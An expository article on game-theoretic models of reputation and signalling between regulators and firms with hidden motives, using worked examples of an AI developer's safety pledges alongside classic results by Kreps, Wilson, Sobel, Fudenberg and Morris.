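# Reputation and signalling by regulators and firms with hidden motives

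## What does it mean to have a reputation when motives are hidden?

In game theory, a player's reputation is what the other players believe about a trait they cannot observe, such as the player's motives or costs. Economists built the first formal models in the early 1980s to explain why a dominant firm might fight a price war at a loss, and political scientists have since applied related tools to election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. The same problem arises between a regulator and the firms it oversees. The regulator seldom knows whether a firm that promises good conduct means it, and the firm seldom knows how strictly the regulator will enforce its rules or whose interests the regulator wants to serve. Each has to judge the other mainly by its conduct, and knows that the other is doing the same.

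In models of hidden motives, a player's reputation is its opponents' belief about its type, which is how Wolitzky (2024) defines the term in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. Everyday speech uses the word more loosely, for a record of past behaviour. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) distinguish two uses in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field. In the "adverse selection" approach, which models of hidden motives take, the others are unsure what kind of player they face, so past conduct is evidence. In the "interpretive" approach, nobody has a hidden trait. Two players cooperate because any lapse would bring retaliation, and an observer may describe them as guarding a reputation, but a long run of good conduct gives no new reason to expect more of it.

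### Types, beliefs and one update

Suppose a firm that develops AI systems pledges to a regulator that outside experts will test each new system before release, though no law yet requires such tests. The firm's type is its hidden motive, which the firm knows and the regulator can only guess at. A sincere firm keeps its word whatever it could gain by breaking it, while an opportunistic firm does so only while doing so is in its interest. Mailath and Samuelson would call the sincere firm a "commitment type", which follows a rule, and the opportunistic firm a "payoff type", which calculates. They add that the distinction is not sharp, since one can always write down payoffs that make following the rule the best choice.

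Before the firm has done anything, the regulator puts the chance that it is sincere at 40 per cent. This is the prior belief. The firm then releases its first system, and it does run the test. How much should the regulator's opinion improve? That depends on how many opportunistic firms would have run the test too. Suppose two thirds of them would. Out of 100 firms like this one, 40 are sincere and all 40 test; 60 are opportunistic and 40 of those test. The regulator sees 80 tests, half of them from sincere firms, so its posterior belief, the one it holds after seeing the conduct, is 50 per cent. Bayes' rule states the same arithmetic in general form. With a prior p, and a probability x that an opportunistic firm does the good deed,

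posterior = p / (p + (1 − p)x) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5.

A firm's reputation is the probability that it is the good type, updated with each new observation. If the firm had skipped the test, that probability would have dropped to zero, because only an opportunistic firm ever skips.

The formula does not include how much good an action does. If every opportunistic firm would test (x = 1), the regulator learns nothing from a test and its estimate stays at 40 per cent, however valuable the test is to the public. If none would (x = 0), a single test proves that the firm is not opportunistic. Firms are also limited in what they can achieve by managing impressions, because a test can raise the regulator's estimate only if the absence of a test would lower it. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that the posterior, averaged over everything the regulator might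 see, must equal the prior. Here the regulator sees a test 80 per cent of the time and ends with an estimate of 50 per cent, and sees none 20 per cent of the time and ends at zero, which averages to 40 per cent.

### Promises and costly acts

The firm's pledge before the test was cheap talk, a message that takes no sacrifice to send and binds nobody. Suppose the regulator can either trust the firm and leave the pledge voluntary, or impose a binding rule. Both types of firm want trust. If saying "we will test" won it, both types would say it, and the regulator, knowing this, would have no reason to listen. Little states the general result that no message can persuade a rational listener when the sender cares only about getting a certain response, whatever the truth. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, reaches a similar view of AI developers. Declarations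 of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and much depends on how easily a firm can make them without behaving ethically.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. In Little's version, the sender puts some weight on getting its way and the rest on the listener making a good decision, and honest talk is possible as long as the weight on getting its way is no more than half. A firm that fears an accident may therefore tell the regulator the truth about a dangerous system.

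Where interests diverge, the regulator needs a costly signal, an act that informs because it costs one type more than another. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, use the example of a second-hand car. The owner of a good car can offer to pay for repairs over the next few months, a warranty that would cost the owner of a bad car far more. The AI firm could similarly submit to a full outside audit of its safety records. Suppose trust is worth 5 to either type of firm. The audit costs a sincere firm 3, mostly in fees and staff time, and an opportunistic firm 7, because the auditors would find its shortcuts and make it fix them. A sincere firm that submits to the audit and wins trust gains 2. An opportunistic firm would lose 2 even if it won the regulator's trust, so it declines, and the regulator can tell the two apart.

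The audit can separate the two types only if it costs sincere firms less than opportunistic ones. If it cost both types 3, opportunistic firms would be as eager for it as sincere ones, and if it cost both 7, nobody would submit. This requirement that the signal be less costly for the good type is called the single-crossing condition. As *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) states it, if a lower type is willing to send a bigger signal in return for better treatment, every higher type must strictly prefer to do so. The name comes from the graph, where the curves joining equally attractive combinations of signal and treatment cross only once for any two types. Sobel also points out that such proof is costly. The sincere firm pays 3 to prove what was already true, and would be better off if the regulator simply knew.

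### What counts as an equilibrium

A prediction in these models is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Little reduces to three requirements. Each type of firm chooses its best action given how the regulator will respond. The regulator chooses its best response given its beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the firm's strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

Equilibria differ in how much the regulator learns. In a separating equilibrium the types act differently and the regulator learns everything, as with the audit. In a pooling equilibrium they act alike and it learns nothing. In a partly pooling equilibrium one type imitates the other some of the time, like the opportunistic firms that ran the test in two cases out of three. Cheap-talk games also have a babbling equilibrium, in which messages have no connection with the truth and the listener ignores them. Sobel notes that this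 equilibrium always exists, even between parties with identical interests, because a speaker who is ignored has no reason to speak carefully, and the listener then has no reason to start paying attention.

One game often has several equilibria because Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an act that no type was expected to take. Suppose neither type submits to the audit, because the regulator would take any firm that did so for an opportunistic one. The belief is odd, but the pooling survives because no firm ever tests it. Kreps and Sobel describe a way to rule out such cases, called the "intuitive criterion". An opportunistic firm could not gain from the audit under any response, since it would pay 7 for something worth 5. A regulator that sees a firm submit should therefore conclude that the firm is sincere. Sincere firms will then submit, which ends the pooling. Critics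 object that the criterion judges deviations against the payoffs of the suspect equilibrium, even though doubt about the equilibrium extends to those payoffs.

### Two periods, solved from the end

In a version without the audit, the firm releases one system this year and another next year. This year it decides whether to run the promised test, which lowers an opportunistic firm's payoff by 2. The regulator sees what the firm does, then either trusts it next year or imposes the binding rule. The regulator's payoff is 1 if it trusts a firm that tests, -1 if it trusts one that does not, and 0 if it imposes the rule. Trust is still worth 5 to the firm.

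One solves such a game backwards, because a player's best choice today depends on what follows. Next year is the last, so an opportunistic firm that has the regulator's trust skips the test because it has no reputation left to protect, while a sincere firm runs it. The regulator foresees this and trusts the firm only if the posterior probability that the firm is sincere is at least 50 per cent.

With a prior of 60 per cent, an opportunistic firm pays 2 for the test this year, keeps its reputation at 60 per cent, collects 5 next year and then breaks its promise. The types pool because both take the test, so the regulator can't tell them apart until the opportunistic firm breaks its promise.

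With a prior of 40 per cent, opportunistic firms cannot all test in equilibrium. If they did, the posterior would stay at 40, the regulator would impose the rule, and the 2 spent on the test would be wasted. If none of them tested, a test would prove sincerity, and any opportunistic firm could gain 5 from being trusted by spending 2 on a test. In the only stable outcome, two thirds of them test, which brings the posterior to exactly 50 per cent and leaves the regulator indifferent. For the opportunistic firm to be indifferent as well, the regulator must grant trust with probability 0.4, so that the expected gain (0.4 × 5) equals the cost of the test. The regulator thus sees the pledge kept 80 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of firms are sincere. Early good conduct is weak evidence of sincerity because concern for reputation leads many opportunistic firms to behave well too.

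If the test cost an opportunistic firm 6 instead of 2, no amount of trust next year would make up for the loss. Such firms would break the pledge at once, which would reveal their type.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, observes that when players repeat the same decision a fixed number of times, only their history and the number of rounds left change. Two periods are enough to capture both, since the regulator can learn in the first, while there is still a future worth protecting, and use what it has learned in the last. The model still omits a good deal. The regulator always sees whether the firm ran the test, whereas Mailath and Samuelson report that when observation is imperfect, reputations can be temporary because the other players gradually work out whom they are dealing with. The firm's type never changes, although real firms acquire new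 owners and managers. With only two periods, the prior also has to be fairly large for reputation to have much effect.

### A small doubt and a long horizon

The founding papers on reputation addressed a problem that Reinhard Selten had described. A chain store faces a potential rival in each of a series of towns. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or fight a costly price war. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The last rival expects this, so fighting in the town before would not deter it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because common sense suggests that the store should fight the early entrants to frighten off the rest.

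In the model in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), rivals assign a small probability to the incumbent being "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary "weak" incumbent loses 1 by fighting, gets 0 by sharing, and earns more than 1 in any market that nobody enters. Suppose a rival gains half a unit if the incumbent shares and loses half a unit if it fights. In the last market, a rival stays out only if it thinks the incumbent is more likely strong than not. With two markets left, a probability above one quarter is enough to keep it out, and the threshold halves with each additional market. With ten left, the threshold is 1 in 1,024, so a rival stays out even if it sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the incumbent is strong. If a rival entered at that stage, a weak incumbent would fight slightly more often than not to protect its reputation, and with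 eleven or more markets left it would always fight. Rivals expect this and stay out, so no fight takes place.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently arrived at the same behaviour from a slightly different doubt. In their model, rivals cannot rule out that the incumbent has a fixed habit of always fighting or always sharing. They trace Selten's paradox to the assumption that the incumbent's motives are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Under that assumption, even a long series of price wars could not change a rival's expectations. Kreps and Wilson add that reputation can matter even when every rival knows that the incumbent is weak, provided the rivals are unsure whether the others know it.

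Kreps and Wilson also studied the case where the incumbent repeatedly faces a single rival that has a hidden type of its own, which is closer to the position of a regulator and a large firm. The result is a game of chicken in which each side bears losses while waiting for the other to give in. They acknowledged that a small doubt about a player's type changes the outcome so much that an analyst who chooses the doubt cleverly can probably obtain any outcome, and that game theory provides no basis for choosing it.

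### Honesty, strictness and benevolence

The chain store wants to look tough. Regulators and firms also want to show other traits, and later models differ in which trait is hidden.

A reputation for honesty concerns whether a party's statements and promises are reliable. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how a party whose motives are uncertain earns trust by being useful, and when it is better off exploiting that trust. Stephen Morris later showed that wanting to seem trustworthy can distort an honest adviser's advice, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, classifies as "bad reputation".

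A regulator's reputation for strictness concerns whether it will enforce a rule when letting the matter drop would be easier. The regulator faces the same problem as the chain store, with firms considering a breach taking the place of the store's rivals.

A regulator with a reputation for benevolence is believed to weigh only the public's interest, whereas a captured regulator also gives weight to the industry's profits. A heavy fine is good evidence that a regulator is strict if lenient regulators rarely impose one. But it is evidence of benevolence only if a captured regulator would have been less likely to impose the same fine, and a captured regulator may be just as likely to do so when the fined firm is a small competitor of the companies that captured it.

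## Why would a dishonest party keep its early promises?

A party that intends to break its word may still keep it at first, because keeping small promises earns trust that it can later exploit for far more than an early breach would bring. A double agent, for example, may pass on accurate intelligence for months and save the false report for the decisive battle. In Sobel's theory of credibility, a party can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so a party with bad motives also has a reason to act reliably for a while.

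In Sobel's basic set-up, an adviser knows a fact that a listener needs for a decision. A "friend" wants the listener to decide well, an "enemy" wants the opposite, and the listener does not know which kind the adviser is. They meet repeatedly, with a new fact each time, and after each decision the listener finds out whether the adviser told the truth. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes the adviser as an enemy, and the listener ignores all later advice. An enemy can therefore mislead the listener only once, and if some decisions matter more than others, it does better to tell the truth when little is at stake and lie when a great deal is.

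Unless friends are very common, enemies cannot all follow this plan. If every enemy stayed truthful until the most important decision, the listener would believe the earlier messages but have good reason to doubt that one. An enemy could then do better by lying earlier, when the listener would still believe the lie. In equilibrium, an enemy gains as much by lying early as by lying late, so some reveal themselves by lying about minor matters and others wait.

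Truthful early advice is useful to the listener even when it comes from an enemy, whose help can be as good as a friend's while the adviser still has enough to lose. Sobel's theory therefore provides a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But the listener cannot tell from the adviser's good conduct when the arrangement will end.

Later work looked more closely at when a party exploits its reputation. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) uses computation and proofs to track how a sender's behaviour changes with its reputation. In one example, a health agency warns the public about an infectious disease. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants it to take them. The public thinks the agency may be a fairly honest type that always warns when the risk is high and raises a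 false alarm only a fixed fraction of the time when the risk is low. A calculating agency can build a reputation by imitating that type.

In the agency's best equilibrium, it raises an alarm every time once its reputation is very high, and the public still complies. More truth-telling would improve its reputation so little that it gains more by using the trust it already has. At lower levels of reputation, it mixes truth with false alarms, and in the computations it tells the truth less often as its reputation improves, with rare exceptions. Mathevet and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal and Toyota's safety recalls as anecdotal evidence that firms relax their standards at the height of their popularity. If a regulator faced such a firm, a long clean record would be a reason to trust the firm more, but also a sign that it had more to gain by abusing that trust.

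### When a lie can pass for a mistake

In Sobel's model, the adviser is never wrong by accident. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to company insiders and financial "gurus" whose private information is good but imperfect, and who can profit from the way prices react to their announcements. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) summarises both models as having a good adviser who tells the truth and a bad adviser who sometimes tells the truth to invest in a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. When information is imperfect, the bad adviser can do this repeatedly, because a false announcement could be an honest mistake.

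Noise in an adviser's information makes dishonesty harder to detect. Suppose the information is right 80 per cent of the time. An honest adviser reports it faithfully and so is wrong in one case out of five. An opportunistic adviser who reverses the report half the time is wrong in one case out of two. If an investor initially puts the probability that the adviser is honest at 50 per cent, one wrong forecast lowers it to about 29 per cent. Two correct forecasts in a row then bring it back to 51 per cent. If the adviser's information were perfect, the same wrong forecast would reduce the probability to zero permanently.

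If a firm declared a new AI system safe based on its own tests and the system later caused harm, the same ambiguity would protect the firm. A regulator that saw only the declaration and the accident could not be sure whether the tests had missed the fault or the firm had found it and said nothing. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where outsiders cannot easily verify truthfulness, concern for reputation may not be enough to keep insiders honest, and the law may need to restrict their trading. Such a restriction reduces what insiders can gain by lying, so it helps even if the public never finds out who lied.

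### A pledge worth keeping for now

A two-period game illustrates the choice facing an opportunistic firm. The firm has pledged to take a safety measure that no law requires. In the first period, it keeps or breaks the pledge, and the regulator sees which. In the second, the regulator chooses light or strict oversight. The regulator initially believes there is a 0.2 probability that the firm is sincere. A sincere firm keeps its pledge and behaves well under light oversight. An opportunistic firm gains 1 by breaking the pledge now and can gain 4 by abusing light oversight later, but it gains nothing under strict oversight.

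The regulator grants light oversight only if it thinks the firm is at least 50 per cent likely to be sincere. This rule is right if trusting an opportunistic firm would harm the public as much as trusting a sincere one would benefit it.

As in the earlier game with the safety test, an opportunistic firm abuses any trust it has in the last period, so its only decision is whether to keep the pledge in the first period. Breaking the pledge proves that the firm is opportunistic, and the regulator responds with strict oversight, so breaking it is worth 1 to the firm. Keeping it is worth 4 times the probability that the regulator then trusts the firm.

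The prior is again too low for every opportunistic firm to keep the pledge, and the later gain too large for none of them to, so they keep it with some probability k between zero and one. As before, a kept pledge must bring the regulator's estimate exactly to the threshold:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8k) = 0.5, which gives k = 0.25.

Out of 100 firms, all 20 sincere ones keep the pledge and so do 20 of the 80 opportunistic ones. Altogether 40 firms keep it, and half of those are sincere.

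The opportunistic firm will mix only if it is also indifferent between keeping and breaking its pledge. If r is the probability that the regulator trusts a firm that kept its pledge, keeping it gives an expected payoff of 4r and breaking it gives 1, so r must be 0.25. The regulator does not have to choose at random, as long as firms cannot predict its decision and put the chance of light oversight at one in four.

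The opportunistic firm's average payoff is 1 whether or not it keeps the pledge, so being able to imitate a sincere firm doesn't make it better off. The imitation hurts sincere firms, which face strict oversight three times out of four even though they keep their word. The regulator gains nothing on average from granting light oversight, because half the firms that receive it abuse it. It benefits only in the first period, when 40 firms in 100 take the safety measure instead of just the 20 sincere ones.

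If the later gain rises from 4 to 40, the share of opportunistic firms that keep their pledges, k, stays at 0.25, because the size of the gain does not appear in the equation that determines k. Instead, the regulator trusts pledge-keepers less often. An opportunistic firm is indifferent when 40r = 1, so r falls to 0.025, or one chance in forty. If the regulator went on trusting one pledge-keeper in four, keeping the pledge would be worth 10 to an opportunistic firm. All opportunistic firms would then keep it, and the regulator would no longer have grounds to trust any firm.

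A breach of trust that brings the firm 40 will probably also do the public more harm. Suppose the harm is nine times what the public saves when the regulator trusts a sincere firm. The regulator should then trust a firm only if it is at least 90 per cent sure the firm is sincere. Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 in the equation gives k ≈ 0.028, so opportunistic firms keep the pledge only about 3 per cent of the time. About 22 firms in 100 now keep it, and 20 of them are sincere. A kept pledge is now much better evidence of sincerity, but the public has lost most of the good conduct that came from opportunistic firms imitating sincere ones.

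| Later gain | Confidence the regulator requires | Opportunists that keep the pledge | All firms that keep it | Sincere share of those | Chance of light oversight after keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 90% | 2.8% | 22% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

For a prior s, a required confidence t, a gain g from breaking the pledge now and a later gain G, the general solution is

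k = s(1 − t) / ((1 − s)t) and r = g / G.

Suppose an opportunistic firm would gain more by breaking its pledge later than by breaking it now. If others' initial belief that the firm is honest is above the level they need to trust it, every opportunistic firm keeps the pledge and waits for a chance to break it. If that belief is below the level they need, only some opportunistic firms keep the pledge.

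The last row of the table shows an opportunistic firm that breaks its pledge at once. Even if the regulator were certain to trust it later, the later gain of 0.5 would not make up for the 1 it gives up by keeping its word. Even when the later gain is 4, the firm breaks its pledge at once if it values a gain next period at less than a quarter of the same gain today. It does the same if it sees less than one chance in four that the second period will come, perhaps because it is about to run out of money or expects a new government to abolish the regulator. Few firms keep their pledges under these conditions, but the regulator can believe those that do.

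The game fixes the stakes of each period in advance, but a regulator can often decide how much to entrust to a firm and when. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), an informed party advises a decision maker who may have a hidden bias, and one of the two chooses how important each decision is. If the possible bias is large and the decision maker's initial reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both sides starts with small decisions and moves on to larger ones.

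The stakes grow at a rate that leaves a biased decision maker indifferent between behaving well and acting on her bias, just as the opportunistic firm is indifferent about keeping its pledge. She does each some of the time, and her reputation improves each time she behaves well. Her reputation could rise faster only if she misbehaved more often now, and the adviser would then stop telling her the truth. If it rose more slowly, it would be too weak to keep the adviser honest when the larger decisions came. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

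Atakan and colleagues also find that neither the adviser nor the decision maker wants a test that exposes a biased decision maker at the start, because once she has revealed her bias, the adviser can no longer communicate with her and both are worse off. A regulator might likewise let a firm release a product to a few users before allowing a wide release, although this schedule also leaves the greatest temptation until last.

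### Promises that a firm cannot keep

In the pledge game, a breach proves that the firm is opportunistic, but real firms also break promises they meant to keep. In 1992 the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric told its workers that they would receive a share of its domestic earnings. Losses at newly acquired foreign operations unexpectedly used up the surplus, and the company struggled to pay high bonuses. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) uses this case to introduce a model in which even an honest party sometimes fails to do what it said it would.

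A long-lived firm meets a series of customers, each of whom deals with it once. In every period, the firm privately learns its current costs, receives a forecast of which actions will be possible, and announces what it intends to do. It then finds out what is actually possible and acts, while the customer decides whether to trust the announcement. An honest firm chooses its promises with its own profit in mind, but it promises only what may prove possible and keeps its word whenever it can. An opportunistic firm can promise anything and then do whatever suits it. Customers see the current promise and whether the firm kept each earlier one, but not why it broke any of them, so they cannot tell whether it was unwilling or unable to keep a promise.

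Fudenberg and colleagues study a reputation for keeping one's word, whereas earlier models often used a reputation for taking one particular action. They illustrate the advantage with a firm that chooses between high and low quality. Its costs are low half the time and high the other half. When customers trust the firm and it delivers high quality, it earns 1 if costs are low and loses 1 if they are high. A firm known for always delivering high quality would therefore break even on average. A firm known for honesty would average 0.5, because it can promise high quality when costs are low, earning 1, and announce low quality when they are high, in which case customers stay away and it earns nothing.

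This average is the firm's "optimal commitment payoff", the most it could earn if it could bind itself to a single action in each period and customers responded accordingly. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that both the honest and the opportunistic firm can secure nearly that much in every equilibrium if three conditions hold. First, the firm must be patient, caring almost as much about future periods as about the present one. Second, when it makes a promise, it must know with high probability what it will be able to do. Third, customers must be somewhat uncertain about what is possible, in the sense that every combination of actions is sometimes the only one available and, whenever the firm itself is unsure, any promise it could make carries some risk of failure.

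A reputation for honesty depends on actions sometimes being impossible because, when the firm is always free to choose, distrust can persist in equilibrium. Suppose customers believe that only an opportunistic firm would promise high quality. An honest firm then avoids the promise, both types announce and deliver low quality, and customers never buy. Customers see nothing that could correct their belief, so the firm earns zero however patient it is.

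Customers cannot treat a promise of high quality as proof of dishonesty if high quality is sometimes a firm's only option. For example, a firm that expects an inspection may find low quality too risky because it could lead to fines or closure. An honest firm in that position has to promise high quality. Customers who still distrust the promise must think the firm is probably opportunistic and about to break its word. Each kept promise is then evidence against their suspicion, so they cannot go on doubting a firm that keeps its word period after period.

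The amount of uncertainty required can be small. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, an earlier version in which the firm knows exactly what it can do before it promises, calculated a guaranteed payoff for almost the same example. Let p be the share of periods with low costs, and let ε be the probability that only high quality is possible and also the probability that only low quality is. A patient firm then earns at least

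(1 − ε)p − 7ε(1 − p).

With p at one half and ε at 1 per cent, the guarantee is 0.46. It approaches the maximum of 0.5 as ε shrinks, but if ε is exactly zero, the equilibrium with no sales becomes possible again.

Honest firms sometimes break promises through no fault of their own, which complicates the argument. Suppose an honest firm has to break 2 promises in 100, while an opportunistic one breaks half. A customer who starts with even odds and sees one breach will think the firm only about 4 per cent likely to be honest. Each kept promise then nearly doubles the odds, so the firm must keep five in a row to return to about even odds. An honest firm can usually do this because it has such a breach only once in 50 promises on average. If honest firms broke 20 promises in 100, customers would forgive a breach more readily but learn less from a kept promise.

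A firm can lose reputation on average even if it keeps every promise it can. This happens if its most profitable promises are also the ones most likely to fail. For example, high quality might prove impossible twice as often as low quality, while customers expect honest firms to promise low quality. A firm that promises high quality in good faith will then fail more often than customers expect of an honest firm, and its record will look more like an opportunist's. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this loss is limited. When customers distrust the firm, a kept promise surprises them and raises its reputation substantially on average. When they trust it, the expected loss from forced breaches is small as long as such breaches are rare. Over a long enough time, the gains outweigh the losses, and customers distrust the firm for only a small fraction of that time.

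The result still holds if word of mouth garbles the firm's record, or if each customer can also see details of a limited number of past promises. Surprisingly, it can fail if customers see the entire history of what the firm promised and did. An honest firm and an opportunistic one may want to make different promises, so with a full history, an opportunistic firm that wants to look honest has to keep its word and also make the promises an honest firm would make, even if they bring it little profit. In one example, it could earn almost 2 per period if customers believed its promises, but in one equilibrium it earns only 1.75.

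The result also fails when an action's value to the customer depends on circumstances only the firm can see. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which high quality benefits customers in one situation and harms them in another. Both types of firm might then keep every promise, and customers would still have no reason to buy, because they could not tell whether the firm had promised the right thing. Similarly, if the value of a safety test depends on dangers known only to the firm, a regulator could confirm that the firm had run every test it announced and still not know whether they were the right tests.

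## When does an honest party say something false to protect its name?

A well-meaning adviser has a reason to lie when the truth is what an adviser with bad motives would say. Sobel, and later Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a good adviser always tells the truth. Morris dropped that assumption and let the good adviser choose her words as strategically as the bad one does. For example, a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War might favour better relations with Cuba without being soft on communism. If she said what she thought about Cuba, listeners would suspect her of communist sympathies and discount her advice on other matters. In Morris's model, the good adviser cares only about the decisions themselves, and she protects her reputation so that people will listen to her next time.

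### Two rounds of advice

An official must choose the scale of a policy, such as a subsidy, that benefits a special interest. The policy is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. An adviser has private evidence that points the right way with probability γ, strictly between one half and one, and she recommends acting or not acting before the official chooses. The ideal scale is 1 if the policy is worthwhile and 0 if it is not. The official's loss is the square of the distance from the ideal, so he does best by setting the scale equal to the probability he gives to the policy being worthwhile. Everyone then learns whether it was, and the same adviser advises on a new, unrelated decision.

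A well-meaning adviser wants exactly what the official wants, while a biased adviser wants the largest possible policy whatever the evidence. The official initially believes that the adviser is well-meaning with probability λ.

In the second round nobody has a reputation left to protect. Leaving aside the babbling equilibrium, the well-meaning adviser reports her evidence and the biased one always recommends action. Advice against acting can then come only from a well-meaning adviser, and the official sets the scale at 1 − γ. After a recommendation to act, he sets it at

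(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

If the evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, this scale is 0.5 when he is sure the adviser is biased, 0.58 when he gives her even odds, and 0.75 when he is sure she means well. Both kinds of adviser therefore want a good reputation going into the second round, because it leads to a larger policy for the biased adviser and ensures that the well-meaning adviser's evidence gets the weight it deserves.

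Now take the first round, and suppose that the well-meaning adviser reports truthfully. The biased adviser recommends action whenever her evidence supports it, and with some probability ν when it does not. This probability cannot be zero. If biased advisers were as truthful as the others, a recommendation to act would do no harm to their reputation, and they would make it every time. By Bayes' rule, the adviser's reputation after the first round is

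- λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν)) if she recommended action and the policy was worthwhile;
- λ(1 − γ) / (λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)(1 − γ + γν)) if she recommended action and it was not;
- λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)) if she advised against acting, whatever the truth turned out to be.

Suppose the prior is 0.5, the evidence is 75 per cent accurate and biased advisers always recommend action (ν = 1), as they do when they care equally about the two decisions. Of 16 advisers, eight are then well-meaning and eight are biased. If the policy is worthwhile, six well-meaning advisers and all eight biased ones recommend it, so recommending it lowers an adviser's reputation to 6/14, or 0.43. If the policy is not worthwhile, two well-meaning advisers recommend it by mistake along with the eight biased ones, and reputation falls to 0.2. Only well-meaning advisers advise against acting, so that advice raises reputation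 to 1 even when it is wrong. Even an adviser who knew for certain that the policy was worthwhile would therefore have a better reputation if she opposed it.

Whether she lies depends on how much the current decision matters to her relative to the later one. Suppose her evidence supports the policy. If she says so, the official chooses a scale of 0.58, and her expected loss is 0.215. If she lies, he chooses 0.25, and her expected loss is 0.438. Lying therefore raises her expected loss in the first round by 0.222. It also guarantees her a perfect reputation in the second round, which reduces her expected loss there from 0.206 to 0.188. This reduction is so small that she lies only if the later decision matters about twelve times as much to her as the current one.

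Morris finds that a well-meaning adviser is less tempted to say something false to protect her reputation when biased advisers care a great deal about the future. To improve their own standing, biased advisers then sometimes advise against acting, so the same advice from her is weaker evidence that she is well-meaning.

### Why stronger concern ends in babbling

In a model of costly signals, the more a good type wants to stand out, the more likely it is to succeed. In Morris's model, however, the first round conveys no information if the well-meaning adviser cares enough about her reputation. The results differ because a false statement in Morris's model does less harm when the official believes it less, and he believes it less as false statements become more common.

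In the numerical case, suppose well-meaning advisers start to hold back half of their recommendations to act. Advisers then often advise against acting despite favourable evidence, so the official responds to that advice with a scale of 0.42 instead of 0.25. He responds to recommendations to act with 0.55 instead of 0.58, because a larger share of them come from biased advisers. The gap between the two responses shrinks from 0.33 to 0.13, so a well-meaning adviser who lies does less damage. A biased adviser who recommends action gains only 0.13 today and loses more than 0.2 in the second round, so she too would rather advise against acting. Once biased advisers do that, advice against acting no longer proves good motives.

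The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose the well-meaning adviser cares very little about the current decision, yet first-round advice still carries some information. Morris shows that she must then sometimes recommend action. She would do so only if advising against it improved her reputation only very slightly, which requires the two kinds of adviser to behave almost identically. But then the official would take a recommendation to act seriously, and making it would hardly harm anyone's reputation. Every biased adviser would therefore always recommend action, which contradicts the requirement that the two kinds behave alike and leaves babbling as the only equilibrium.

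The official loses information in this way, but his decisions are not biased on average, because he knows why advisers hold back and allows for it. The average scale of the policy therefore stays at one half in every equilibrium. Morris also notes that babbling is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which is when bad advice does least harm. A longer relationship does not reliably help, because it gives a truthful adviser more time to earn a good name but also more future decisions for which a good name is useful. Morris constructs an infinite-horizon case in which even a very patient adviser would not always tell the truth.

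### Is the official better off judging his adviser?

Concern for reputation can stop an adviser from giving good advice, so an official might do better to ignore what he learns about the adviser. Morris compares the two-round game with one in which a different official makes the second decision, knowing nothing about the first round. The two games differ because of three effects.

Through the discipline effect, a biased adviser with a reputation to protect sometimes reports evidence against the policy. This effect is largest for advisers of middling reputation, because one more report hardly changes a reputation that is already very good or very bad. Through the sorting effect, the official learns whom he is dealing with and can weigh later advice accordingly. Both effects help the official. Through the third, which Morris calls the political correctness effect, he loses sincere advice from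 well-meaning advisers.

In the numerical case, the official's expected loss is 0.25 without advice and 0.229 with advice from someone who has an even chance of being biased. If well-meaning advisers stay truthful in the first round, what he learns about his adviser reduces the second-round loss further, to 0.225. There is no discipline effect here, because biased advisers recommend action regardless. If the first round is babbling, his loss in that round returns to 0.25, and his second-round loss stays at 0.229 because he has learned nothing about the adviser. Babbling eliminates both the discipline and sorting effects, so an official who expects it would be better off if he could commit to forgetting the first round.

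### Which assumptions matter

The most important assumption is that the suspected bias runs in one known direction. Sobel's enemy and Benabou and Laroque's dishonest guru would oppose good policies and support bad ones, so neither recommendation is typical of a bad adviser, and a good one can tell the truth without harming her reputation. Morris shows that advisers also tell the truth if the official fears two opposite biases equally, but only when they have just two possible messages. With a finer range of messages, advisers choose ones nearer the middle to avoid resembling either extreme.

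An adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake is also harder to silence. Lying bothers her even if nobody believes the lie, so her reason to avoid it no longer weakens as lies become common.

The adviser's evidence must also be imperfect and impossible to verify. If it were always right, the official could treat anyone whose advice proved wrong as biased, and advisers who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. The same holds if an adviser could show afterwards what evidence she had. In Morris's model, the official learns whether the policy was worthwhile, but never what the adviser knew when she spoke.

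If the official delegated the decision to a well-meaning adviser, she could prove her motives with a costly signal. She would choose a policy smaller than she thought right, and so small that no biased adviser would be willing to copy it. The model also assumes that the official cannot promise in advance to pay for accurate advice or to follow a fixed rule. Morris accepts that the official would generally make such a promise if he could, and thinks the model best fits public debate, where speaker and listener have no other dealings.

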